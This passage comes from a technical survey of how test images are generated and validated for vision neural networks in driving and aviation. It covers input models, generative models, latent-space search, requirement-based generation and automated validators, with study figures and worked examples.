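Testers can restrict the perception property to the attributes that matter, such as where the pedestrians are. SMIRK's 50 cm tolerance is a restricted property of this kind. Girard-Satabin and colleagues keep perception separate from the driving decision so that engineers do not have to prove the perception property again for a country with different traffic rules.

If two descriptions in S produce the same image, the network has to give the same answer for both, so it can meet the requirement only if the descriptions are within 2ε of each other. A boy completely hidden behind the van breaks this condition, because the image is the same whether he is 15 m or 18 m away. The testers have to remove such scenes from S or exempt them in Φ.

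The guarantee is relative to S and g. If S contains no wheelchair users, the formula can be true of a network that never detects one. Girard-Satabin and colleagues say that for a network to generalise from simulated images, the images must be realistic enough that the network does not learn the simulator's simplifications, and varied enough to cover the situations it will meet. The formula includes neither condition, and neither can be proved, because both compare the simulator with the set of real images, which has no definition. The CAMUS demonstration was an exhaustive proof for black-and-white images of up to 7 × 7 pixels with one-pixel obstacles, and its developers left realistic simulators to later work.

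### Editing the drawing behind an image

Some tasks don't need a three-dimensional scene. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, introduced DeepJanus, which derives a small input model from each image it starts with. For handwritten digits it works like this:

1. A tracing program turns the 28 × 28 pixel image into a vector drawing made of smooth curves. Each curve has a start point, an end point and two control points that set its bend.
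2. DeepJanus moves some of these points slightly.
3. A graphics library turns the drawing back into a 28 × 28 image.

The result still looks like a pen stroke, because smooth curves cannot produce scattered noise. The label carries over from the original image.

DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar inputs where the network gets one right and the other wrong, favouring pairs that differ from those it has already found. Together the pairs mark the border of the region where the network works. A digit classifier has a real weakness if the failing digits near the border are still easy to read, but not if it fails only on digits that a person couldn't read either.

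Riccio and Tonella also applied the method to a simulated car that steers from camera images. The input model describes a road by control points along its centre line. The start and end of the drive must differ, the road must fit in a square of fixed size, and it must not cross itself. A well-trained steering network failed almost only on roads that broke American highway design guidelines, while a poorly trained one also failed on many ordinary roads. All the roads had two lanes on flat ground in clear weather, so the result concerns only the shape of the road.

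In their later comparison of test generators, Riccio and Tonella did not run DeepJanus on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes such as "cat" and "pizza". They had found no effective model for images that complex. For the same reason, *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) does not run DeepJanus on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller photographs. A few curves capture nearly everything that matters about a pen stroke, but they leave out the texture, shading and background that also matter in a photograph of a pizza.

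Even photographs of digits are hard to model this way. When Riccio and Tonella used the same curves for house numbers, the tool kept the outlines but lost the colours. The resulting black-and-white digits looked nothing like the dataset, although people could still read many of them.

### Cameras written as equations

A game engine is a poor renderer for anyone who wants to know exactly how g works. Grand Theft Auto V is closed-source, so testers can't inspect how it computes a pixel. A geometric camera model is the most explicit kind of input model, because every pixel follows from a short calculation. A point x metres to the right of the camera and z metres ahead appears in column

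u = F · x / z + u₀

where F is the camera's focal length in pixels and u₀ is the middle column. The same calculation put the boy beside the van at column 477, with F = 806 and u₀ = 376.

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses this kind of model for a network that lands an aircraft. The runway is two parallel lines, 40 m apart and 3,000 m long. Four numbers describe the scene: the aircraft's pitch angle, its height, its sideways offset and its distance along the runway. A pixel is 1 if a line passes through it and 0 otherwise. With the camera from the braking example, a runway starting 1 km ahead would be 32 pixels wide at the near end and 8 at the far end.

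Santa Cruz and Shoukry argue that geometric models can still be used to check vision systems that learned from data, though they accept that such models were a poor basis for building vision systems. They modelled the camera as a neural network with hand-set weights and joined it to the network under test, so that existing verification tools could analyse both together.

Two lines leave out most of what a camera sees at an airport. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (2023) divides the image into the runway and everything else, and models only the runway exactly. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends the approach to other flat objects of known shape, such as a stop sign built from eight polygons. The parameters of its camera model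 come from the camera's specifications and the sign's dimensions rather than from training.

Their guarantee on the estimated camera position has clear conditions:

- The sign is completely in view.
- The image is black and white.
- Camera positions that produce the same image are close together.
- The real image differs from the computed one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise.

A separate stage finds the sign and filters out other objects. In a test with a real event camera, which records changes in brightness, the estimates stayed within the guaranteed error bound.

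The method suits signs and runway markings but not pedestrians, who are not flat and have no fixed shape, so the braking network still needs a conventional renderer.

### Where the list of conditions comes from

Experts usually write the ODD early in development, from experience and industry standards. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides the ODD into a taxonomy, which lists parameters, such as a car's speed, and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters depend on each other. For example, a car's smallest possible turning radius grows with its speed. Experts can often give the ranges, but the dependencies are much harder to write down, especially those involving weather.

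Language models can now help write these programs, and *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares models of different sizes at writing driving scenarios in Scenic. Writing a program with a model's help takes less work, but somebody still has to decide whether the program covers the right conditions.

Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, derive the ODD from recorded data instead. Each record is a point xᵢ whose coordinates are the values of the parameters. The method surrounds it with a bell-shaped function:

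αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

This local affinity is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 further away. The matrix Σᵢ sets how fast it falls, and points with close neighbours get wider functions than isolated ones. The overall affinity of a condition x combines all of them:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two recorded points each give x an affinity of 0.6, the combined value α(x) is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The condition x belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers hold back some of the records and decide what share of valid conditions they will accept excluding by mistake, such as 10%. If they also have records from outside the ODD, the method narrows the most influential functions until the affinity at those points is low enough.

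They tested this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODD they knew. More than 99% of the validation points that the method accepted belonged to the ODD. But with the threshold set for 10% exclusions, it accepted only 59% of the points that belonged to the ODD for one part and 46% for the other. The method left out large regions of the ODD because they contained no recorded states. The 10% limit applies to new records that resemble the old ones, not to every valid condition.

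Unsafe conditions in the records also stay in the ODD unless somebody marks them. Christensen and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a supplement to expert knowledge.

These sources differ in how they treat a condition that nobody wrote down:

| Source of the input model | Unlisted combination of listed attributes | Attribute nobody listed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert list of specific scenes | Missing | Missing |
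| Attributes with ranges and dependencies | Included, unless a dependency rules it out | Missing |
| ODD derived from records | Included if similar conditions were recorded | Missing |

The entry in the last cell is true even if the car drove past the thing in question, because the method works on a table of parameter values. If that table has no column for electric scooters, a scooter in the camera footage doesn't change the derived ODD.

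### Attributes nobody thought of

The main objection to formal input models is that they contain only what their writers thought of, in a simplified form. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal accident in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, a case they say a human test designer would hardly have come up with.

A program that samples scenes at random might have produced a white truck against a bright sky even if nobody had foreseen the combination. If 5% of the vehicles are white trucks and 10% of the skies are bright, and the two are independent, one scene in 200 has both. So the objection is weaker for unforeseen combinations than for missing attributes. If the renderer gives every sky the same moderate brightness, the white truck will stand out in every image, however many the testers generate.

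The simplified images also lack variety. The Scenic experiment could change the cars' colours, but it had only 13 car shapes. If testers render 10,000 images of single cars, each shape appears about 770 times. If the correlation between failures on two images of the same shape is 0.1, then by the formula for video clips, the set provides only as much evidence about cars in general as about 130 independent images.

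Testers can refine the model with data from the field, but only after a missing condition has turned up. If a car fails in a flood, for example, they can add water depth to the scene description and render a thousand flooded streets. The debugging experiment with Scenic shows how much they can get from one failure, and Christensen and colleagues count the ability to grow with new records as an advantage of a data-driven ODD. However, a rare condition can take a long time to turn up. If it occurs on average once per million kilometres, a fleet has a 37% chance of not meeting it in a million kilometres of driving. Somebody also has to work out which new attribute explains the failure.

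The other reply is to restrict the claim. The testers then say only that the network works for the scenes in S as g renders them, and the makers add that the car should operate only in such conditions. This is honest, but the car must then detect when it has left those conditions. Christensen and colleagues suggest monitoring the affinity α(x) during operation and raising a warning as it falls. This works when the values of listed attributes are unusual, such as a rare combination of speed and altitude, but not when the unusual attribute is unlisted. If a scooter crosses a dry street at noon, every listed value is ordinary and the affinity stays high. SMIRK's second network is more likely to detect such a case, because it compares the camera image itself with the training data, but it can also make mistakes and needs testing too.

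## Training a generative model and sampling from it

A trained generator can produce an electric scooter even if nobody listed scooters as an attribute, provided its training images contained some. But it returns only pixels, without a scene description that would supply the label automatically, so the tester needs another way to establish what the image shows.

### From a latent vector to an image

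*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, by Kang, Feldt and Yoo, uses latent vectors of 400 numbers for handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels. Most vectors drawn from the right distribution decode to something like a digit, while most random arrays of pixels don't resemble one, so the latent space is a much better place to look for test images than the input space.

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder reconstructs the image from that vector. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction. It also pulls the vectors towards a standard normal distribution, which leaves few gaps between them, so a small change to a vector usually changes the image only a little. VAEs tend to lose fine detail. For example, if a vector doesn't specify exactly where the spokes of a bicycle wheel are, the decoder minimises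 its average error by drawing a grey disc.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The images are usually sharper than a VAE's, but nothing forces the generator to cover everything in the training data. A generator that produces convincing images of adults in daylight can do well in training without ever producing an image of a child at night. This failure, called mode collapse, is a problem for testers because they can't tell from the generated images that a group is missing.

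In a diffusion model, the starting noise is the latent vector, and a text prompt often guides the steps that turn it into an image. Diffusion models produce detailed images and are less prone to mode collapse, but they are slow because every step runs a large network.

Kang and colleagues illustrate the advantage of latent vectors by blending images of two digits. Averaging the pixels superimposes the digits, but encoding both images, averaging their latent vectors and decoding the result produces a single digit with an intermediate shape.

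### Searching the latent space for failures

A good network handles most random samples from a generator correctly, so testers usually search for failures rather than sample at random. SINVAD, a method from Kang and colleagues, uses a VAE for this search. Among the images that change the classifier's prediction, it ranks highest the one whose latent vector is closest to the original image's.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used a similar search that works with all three kinds of generator:

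1. Take a latent vector whose image should show a known class, and check that the classifier gets it right. This vector is the seed. If the classifier gets it wrong, discard it.
2. Make 25 mutated copies, z′ = z + δε, where ε is a vector of standard normal random numbers and δ is the step size.
3. Generate an image from each vector, run the classifier on it and compute its fitness.
4. If any fitness is negative, return that image as a failure and stop.
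5. Otherwise keep the ten vectors with the lowest fitness. Fill the other 15 places by crossover: cut two of the ten at the same random point, join the first part of one to the second part of the other, and mutate the result.
6. Clip every number to the range that occurred during the generator's training, and return to step 3, at most 250 times.

If the best fitness has not improved since the last round, the search doubles δ. Once it improves, δ goes back to its starting value. The fitness of an image x is the classifier's score for the expected class minus its best score for any other class:

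fitness(x) = σ_expected(x) − max σ_other(x)

The scores come from the classifier's softmax layer, so they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The fitness is negative exactly when a class other than the expected one has the highest score. The classifier is then wrong, assuming the expected class still applies.

Suppose a classifier sorts parts of a camera image into pedestrian, cyclist and empty street, and the seed shows a pedestrian. This table uses invented scores and shows only three of the 25 mutated copies.

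| Image | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Empty street | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Copy A | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Copy B | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Copy C | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Child of A and B | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.47 | −0.06 |

No copy has a negative fitness yet, so the search keeps A and B, drops C and combines A and B. If latent vectors had only four numbers, A might be (0.2, −1.1, 0.7, 0.4) and B might be (0.5, −0.8, 0.1, 1.3). Joining the first half of A to the second half of B gives the child (0.2, −1.1, 0.1, 1.3), and mutation with δ = 0.1 might turn it into (0.32, −1.14, 0.13, 1.39). The classifier now gives "empty street" a higher score than "pedestrian", so the search stops.

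A person still has to check whether the image shows a pedestrian. If it does, the braking network has a weakness. But the fitness also falls if the mutations gradually erase the pedestrian, and then "empty street" is the correct output.

SINVAD's images often have this problem, partly by design. Kang and colleagues had more than 500 people rate how much 800 images resembled each of two classes. The images were real, generated by SINVAD, or produced by one of two attacks that alter pixels directly. People found SINVAD's images the most ambiguous, by a small to medium margin over the better of the two attacks. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the latent space matches human perception, because a search confined to realistic digits can confuse a good classifier only by producing a confusing digit.

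An image halfway between a 7 and a 9 shows where the classifier's boundary lies, but neither answer is clearly wrong. Such images are therefore better for finding out which classes a network mixes up than for finding errors. When Kang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the training images, SINVAD revealed the problem sooner than the standard test set did.

### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models compared

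Maryam and colleagues ran their search on five tasks: handwritten digits, house numbers, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, teddy bears from ImageNet, and pizzas from ImageNet. Each generator supplied 100 seeds per task, and they tried two step sizes, one ten times the other. They then asked 364 people what the misclassified images showed. They chose people over automated validators, which don't check whether the label still applies.

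Each group of three numbers in the table counts the misclassified images, the misclassified images that two assessors both judged valid, and the valid ones that still showed the expected class. Only the third number counts usable failures.

| Task | Generator | Correct seeds | Small steps | Large steps | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | VAE | 99 | 4 / 2 / 2 | 99 / 73 / 36 | 0.3 ms |
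| | GAN | 99 | 8 / 6 / 5 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 0.7 ms |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 44 / 20 / 6 | 87 / 35 / 12 | 961 ms |
| House numbers | VAE | 66 | 33 / 17 / 7 | 66 / 26 / 8 | 4.1 ms |
| | GAN | 84 | 36 / 11 / 5 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 1.8 ms |
| | Diffusion | 95 | 66 / 26 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 | 1,213 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 32 / 17 / 5 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 2.5 ms |
| | GAN | 69 | 46 / 21 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 1.7 ms |
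| | Diffusion | 87 | 78 / 47 / 29 | 87 / 54 / 37 | 1,903 ms |
| Teddy bears | VAE | 14 | 14 / 11 / 9 | 14 / 14 / 9 | 11.9 ms |
| | GAN | 85 | 85 / 63 / 23 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 20.7 ms |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 86 / 79 / 39 | 87 / 82 / 46 | 1,946 ms |
| Pizzas | VAE | 25 | 25 / 23 / 21 | 25 / 20 / 15 | 11.9 ms |
| | GAN | 99 | 87 / 77 / 36 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 20.7 ms |
| | Diffusion | 73 | 71 / 70 / 65 | 73 / 73 / 63 | 1,946 ms |

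With large steps, the search found a misclassification from almost every seed, so comparing the number of misclassifications does little to show which generator is best. The number of usable failures varies much more. On CIFAR-10 with large steps, diffusion produced 37, GANs 5 and VAEs 4. (Maryam and colleagues write that diffusion preserved up to 32 times as many labels as GANs here, but the counts in their table give a factor of about seven.) On handwritten digits, however, GANs produced 42, VAEs 36 and diffusion 12.

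The VAEs' main problem on photographs arose before the search started. Their seeds are real test images that the encoder compresses and the decoder redraws, and the classifier recognised only 14 of the 100 redrawn teddy bears. Even the best generator's output needed a lot of checking by the assessors. Of the 82 valid teddy bear failures from diffusion with large steps, 36 no longer showed a teddy bear.

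Diffusion also needs far more computing time. On CIFAR-10 with large steps, a search took about 26 rounds with a GAN and 14 with diffusion. At 25 images per round, generating the images for all the GAN searches takes a little over a minute, or about 15 seconds per usable failure. For diffusion it takes about 16 hours, or 26 minutes per usable failure. But people have to look at about 14 GAN images to find a usable one, compared with two or three from diffusion, so a team whose assessors are well paid may prefer diffusion.

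The diffusion model's lead on photographs may come partly from its training data rather than its architecture. The VAEs and GANs learned only from the classifier's own training set, while the diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, had already learned from a much wider collection of pictures before the researchers fine-tuned it. The results also date from 2024, and stronger image generators have appeared since.

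### Moving latent vectors towards the average

Many GANs have a control that trades variety for realism. It moves each latent vector w part of the way towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Truncation is a form of latent regularisation that scales a latent vector's distance from the average by a factor ψ. At ψ = 1 the vector doesn't change, and at ψ = 0.6 it keeps 60% of its distance. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) measured how truncation affects test images.

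They used GANs trained on handwritten digits, items of clothing and CIFAR-10. In most runs, they mixed a seed's latent vector with one from a rival class and searched for the smallest share of the rival vector that changed the classifier's prediction. The target was 25 images with a changed prediction per run. Two people then judged whether each image was a valid example of the seed's class, which checked both validity and the label.

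The table gives the number of seeds the search used, followed by the number of valid images out of 25.

| Setting | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 504 / 11 | 431 / 23 | 275 / 13 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 455 / 20 | 392 / 24 | 158 / 17 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 448 / 17 | 526 / 25 | 118 / 16 |
| Adaptive | 161 / 15 | 169 / 22 | 255 / 13 |
| First flip | 499 / 19 | 93 / 25 | 266 / 16 |

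In the adaptive setting, the search lowers ψ separately for each seed, only as far as necessary for the image to pass automatic checks. This can keep seeds that the search would otherwise discard, many of which lie close to the classifier's decision boundary. The "first flip" setting has no rival class, and the search lowers ψ until the predicted class changes.

On digits, truncation at ψ = 0.6 reduced the number of seeds needed to find one valid failure from 46 to 23, and the adaptive setting reduced it to 11. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive setting barely helped. The samples are small, and a rise from 13 to 17 valid images out of 25 could easily be due to chance. Merabishvili and colleagues also tested only one family of GANs.

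For a safety test, the loss of variety is the bigger worry. Truncation at ψ = 0.6 reduced the average perceptual distance between valid images from 0.194 to 0.152 on digits and from 0.424 to 0.383 on CIFAR-10, although the adaptive setting raised it to 0.252 on digits. The network has seen many examples of average pedestrians. Someone in a wheelchair or an animal costume probably lies far from the average, and truncation makes such images rarer while making the rest more believable.

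### Generating images for a written requirement

Latent search finds failures wherever they occur, but a test team often starts from a specific requirement, such as a traffic rule, and wants images to which it applies. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for obtaining such images.

Each requirement has the form "if a precondition holds, then the network shall do something". One example, based on Virginia's law against following too closely, is that if a vehicle is within 10 m, in front and in the same lane, then the network shall not accelerate. The precondition is narrower than the law, since 10 m is closer than the law allows, and the postcondition is milder, since it doesn't require braking. So any network that violates the requirement also breaks the law.

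The method has four steps:

1. Label every training image with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "within 10 meters" or "in the same lane". Software does this automatically.
2. Select the images whose terms satisfy the precondition.
3. Fine-tune a text-to-image diffusion model on those images, with the precondition as their caption.
4. Generate new images from the same caption, run the network on them and check the postcondition.

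The labelling software varies with the data. For driving images, a program builds a graph of the vehicles, lanes and traffic lights in the scene and extracts the terms from it. For portraits and animals, Mozumder and colleagues asked a visual question-answering model yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is wearing glasses. For digits, they used measurements of thickness, height and slant.

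The postcondition is the oracle. To test "shall not accelerate", a program only has to check whether the network's acceleration output is above zero. The team doesn't need a label for each image, as long as the image satisfies the precondition. For the braking network, a requirement might be that if a pedestrian is within 20 m and in the car's path, the network shall report a pedestrian.

Mozumder and colleagues first gave the precondition to Flux, a large diffusion model, without fine-tuning it. The images seemed to match the text but didn't look like images from the car's camera. Some cars faced the wrong way, and the camera's viewpoint moved up and down from one image to the next. A network might fail on such an image because of the viewpoint, which is unrelated to the requirement. Fine-tuning brought the images much closer to the real data. For the close-vehicle requirement, a standard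 measure of the distance between two sets of images fell from 0.149 to 0.036. For portraits, fine-tuning made hardly any difference on average, presumably because Flux had already learned from many faces.

Fine-tuning took 50 to 85 minutes per requirement on one graphics processor. Fine-tuning separately for each requirement worked better than training one model for all of them.

The experiments covered six requirements for digits, six for portraits, seven for driving and four for animals in ImageNet. For the 19 digit, portrait and driving requirements, the generated images met their precondition 91.9% of the time, according to classifiers trained to check this, though the average for driving was lower, at 82.3%. The tests produced failures on 17 of these 19. On the animal requirements, three leading classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests. Some failures were debatable, such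 as a moth on a daisy that the classifiers labelled "daisy".

Mozumder and colleagues report a false alarm rate below 11.5%, but that is a share of all tests. False alarms can be a far larger share of the failures. Under one requirement, the car must accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 m ahead. The researchers examined 30 failures, and all 30 images showed a vehicle within 10 m, so the network was right not to accelerate. The generator had apparently not learned the distance. When the researchers removed training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 m ahead and fine-tuned the generator again, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that was also a false alarm.

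Another result pointed to a fault in the requirement. The network often failed to slow down for a red or yellow light, but in the failures the researchers inspected, the light was far down the road. They suggest adding a distance to the requirement, such as "within 25 meters". A formal input model has the same kind of gap when its writers leave out an attribute.

The driving images in this study came from a simulator, so the fine-tuned generator learned to imitate simulated images. The method should also work with recordings from a real car, but labelling those automatically would be harder.

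### Radiance fields and driving world models

If a car under test brakes for a pedestrian and the car in the recording did not, the recording soon has no images for the test car's new camera position. Neural radiance fields and world models can generate those images.

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network trained on photographs of a single scene. It takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour c and a density σ. To draw a pixel, a program follows a ray from the camera through that pixel and adds up the colours along it:

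C = ∫ T(t) σ(t) c(t) dt

Here t is the distance along the ray and T(t) is the probability that the ray gets that far without hitting anything. If the ray meets a van after 8 m, the density is near zero up to the van and high at its surface. T is close to zero behind the van, so the pixel takes the van's colour.

In *NeRF-To-Real Tester*, Weihl, Wehbe and Wąsowski (2024) trained NeRFs on five underwater walls and five vehicles, each from roughly 300 to 500 images. They moved the virtual camera while keeping the object in view, and compared the outputs of eight vision components before and after each move. This test doesn't require labels, because a classifier should classify a truck the same way from a slightly higher viewpoint. One small classifier classified a vehicle as a trash can after the camera moved.

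Training took about an hour and a half per scene. Rendering is slow, at 0.6 images per second in full HD, but nobody has to build a three-dimensional model by hand. Where the photographs cover the scene poorly, the NeRF draws blurred patches or "ghost walls", and Weihl and colleagues leave open how these affect the components. Each model also covers only one scene. A NeRF of a dry street by day can show that street from a new angle, but not on a wet night.

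World models are less limited to one place. They generate the next camera image from the previous ones and the car's actions. NVIDIA says its model OmniDreams can show a right turn at an intersection where the recorded car drove straight. The model isn't limited to places near the recorded path because it generates these views instead of reconstructing them from the recording.

Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Further training taught it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo says the model is meant for exploring situations its cars have never directly observed. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo's cars had by then driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver and billions of miles in simulation.

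Baidu has a similar plan for its robotaxis. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) quotes the head of Baidu's world-model team, who says that each new software version is road-tested for more than 700,000 km with a safety operator on board. A version may carry passengers only if it completes this distance without a dangerous situation. By the 3/n rule, this supports a claim of at most one dangerous situation per about 230,000 km. Each new city also requires more driving. Baidu wants its model, Apollo World, to replace part of this road testing with simulations in which other road users react to the car instead of repeating their recorded movements.

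These are companies' accounts of their own products, and a convincing video is weak evidence that a network would behave the same way on the road. There is also a risk of leakage if a network is trained and tested on images from the same world model, because it may pass by having adapted to how that model draws pedestrians. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes the Waymo model as a source of rare scenarios for training.

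### Whether the generator misses what the network misses

A generator learns from the same kind of data as the network it is used to test. If the recordings contain hardly any wheelchair users, the network may fail to detect them, and the generator may fail to produce images of them. The test would then not reveal the network's errors on the people it puts most at risk.

Sampling at random from even a perfect generator would produce rare cases only as often as they occur in the training images. If one pedestrian in 5,000 in those images uses a wheelchair, 10,000 sampled pedestrians would include about two wheelchair users. A GAN with mode collapse might produce none. Latent search can focus on particular regions of the latent space, but it cannot find images the generator is unable to produce.

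Kang and colleagues note that their VAE was trained on only a small sample of all realistic images and may represent the rest badly. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a review of 91 studies, lists poor generalisation to unseen or underrepresented data as a limitation of several families of generative models.

Text control partly solves the problem of rare inputs, because a tester can ask for a wheelchair user instead of waiting for one to turn up at random. For digits and portraits, Mozumder and colleagues chose combinations of features that usually occurred in less than 1% of the images, and still generated 1,000 tests for each combination. But they needed some matching images for the fine-tuning. A generator can also produce an image that doesn't match its caption, as happened with the green-light requirement.

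Pre-training on wider data can also add things that are absent from the car's own recordings. Flux was already good at drawing faces before anyone fine-tuned it, and Waymo relies on the same effect for road scenes. A large collection of videos probably includes many wheelchairs, floods and overturned lorries, but few filmed by a car's front camera at the right height. The generator then has to combine what it learned about floods from those videos with what it learned about the camera from the car's recordings. Testers also rarely know what the pre-training data contained, so they can't tell which rare cases are still missing.

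The third reply is that generators recombine features. A generator trained on images of wet streets by day and dry streets by night may be able to produce a wet street at night. Random sampling from a formal input model can likewise combine white trucks with bright skies, but both methods can only combine features already in the training images or the model. A trained generator has more difficulty when features interact. Headlights leave long bright streaks on a wet road at night, which don't appear in images of wet days or dry nights. A renderer can calculate the streaks from the physics of reflection, while a generator trained without examples of them can only extrapolate from other images.

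Testers can measure how well these replies hold for a particular generator. They can choose a condition for which they have recordings, such as wet nights, remove it from the fine-tuning data and then use the generator to produce images of it. If the network misses 10% of pedestrians in the real recordings and 2% in the generated ones, the generated images lack whatever makes wet nights hard. Similar miss rates would be encouraging, but testers can't make this comparison for the conditions that matter most, because they have no recordings of them.

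## Checking that generated images are valid and correctly labelled

A search through a latent space stops when the network's output differs from the expected label. The software then reports a failure, but it has only found a disagreement, and the network may be right. Testers can settle this in three steps:

1. Check validity. If nobody can confidently give the image a label from the task's domain, discard it.
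2. Confirm the label. If the image shows something other than the expected class, correct the label.
3. Compare the network's output with the confirmed label, and count a failure only if they differ.

The person checking a label should not know the network's output, because it could sway a close decision. An image with a corrected label can stay in the test set.

### Why wrong labels pile up among the failures

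Suppose a generator produces 1,000 valid images, 30 of which no longer show the class they are labelled with, and the network classifies 99% of images correctly. The network misclassifies about 10 of the 970 correctly labelled images. It also classifies nearly all of the other 30 correctly, but the test records these answers as failures because they don't match the labels. About 30 of the 40 reported failures are therefore false, although only 3% of the labels are wrong.

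Searching for failures makes this worse, because the easiest way to change a good network's answer may be to change what the image shows. In their earlier work on DeepJanus, Riccio and Tonella found that failure-inducing images were more likely to be invalid when the network under test was good.

### Two validators based on reconstruction error

Checking every image by hand is slow, so researchers have built automated validators. Two well-known ones, DAIV and SelfOracle, use a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same images as the network under test. The VAE usually reconstructs other kinds of images less accurately, so both validators reject an image if its reconstruction error is above a threshold. They set this threshold differently.

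*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) introduces Distribution-Aware Input Validation (DAIV). Its VAE returns a mean and a spread for each pixel, which give a probability of reconstructing the original image. Testers calculate this probability for a set of ordinary images and a set of anomalous ones, then choose the threshold that best separates the two. For handwritten digits, the anomalous set contained pictures of clothing.

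SelfOracle, originally developed for self-driving systems, needs no anomalous images. It fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the VAE's errors on the training data. If g(e) is the fitted density of the error e, the threshold θ satisfies

∫ g(e) de = α, integrated from θ to infinity

where α is the false-alarm rate the testers will accept. With α = 1%, SelfOracle rejects about one in a hundred images that resemble the training data.

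DAIV's threshold depends on which images the testers choose as anomalous. Clothing looks very different from digits, so a threshold that separates the two may not work for badly distorted digits. SelfOracle's threshold does not account for invalid images.

### How the validators compare with people

Riccio and Tonella's 2022 study, the standard comparison at the time, tested five generators on handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations change values inside a generative model, and DeepJanus edits a drawing of the image. Each generator supplied 100 misclassified images for each of the two digit tasks, and all but DeepJanus supplied 20 for ImageNet.

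The study used 220 human assessors, two for each image, and dropped images on which the two disagreed about validity. On average, the automated validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because people considered most of the images valid. By the same averaging, a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with them about 88% of the time. The study's counts, summed over all generators and tasks, show where the validators went wrong.

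| Validator's decision | Valid to people (819 images) | Invalid to people (95 images) |
|---|---|---|
| DAIV accepted | 603 | 55 |
| DAIV rejected | 216 | 40 |
| SelfOracle accepted | 712 | 66 |
| SelfOracle rejected | 107 | 29 |

All 29 images that SelfOracle correctly rejected were black-and-white house numbers from DeepJanus. The assessors agreed on 76 of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers and accepted 46 of them. Both validators rejected all 46 because the training images are in colour.

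SINVAD's ImageNet pictures had the opposite problem, as both validators accepted all 20, but the assessors agreed on only ten and considered six of those valid. The validators also accepted every ImageNet picture from the other generators. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it learns to redraw almost any texture or edge, even in an image with no recognisable object.

DAIV did worst on DeepXplore's handwritten digits. It rejected 65 of the 75 that people could read and accepted all 18 that they couldn't. DeepXplore often changes the background, which is always black in the training images, and this raises the reconstruction error without making the digit harder to read. DeepXplore also turns some images almost completely white or black, and these are probably easy for a VAE to reconstruct.

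### From 100 reported failures to six

Neither validator checks the label. SINVAD reported 100 failures on images of house numbers that should all have shown a 5, and both validators accepted every image. The two assessors agreed on 74 images and considered 67 of them valid. Only 9% of those 67, about six images, still showed a 5 and were therefore true failures.

The same calculation for all five generators gives these results:

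| Generator | Reported failures | Assessors agreed | Valid | Valid and still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 100 | 68 | 52 | about 41 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 73 | 70 | about 35 |
| SINVAD | 100 | 74 | 67 | about 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | 100 | 75 | 61 | about 28 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 76 | 46 | about 4 |

People confirmed about 114 of the 500 reported failures. The five generators had the same number of reported failures, but DeepXplore had ten times as many confirmed failures as DeepJanus.

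DLFuzz changes images only slightly, yet for half of its valid house-number images, people did not see a 5. Some of the original photographs were probably already hard to read, since they are only 32 pixels wide. Human labels are less reliable on such images. Testers can check whether the originals were legible by showing them to the assessors as well.

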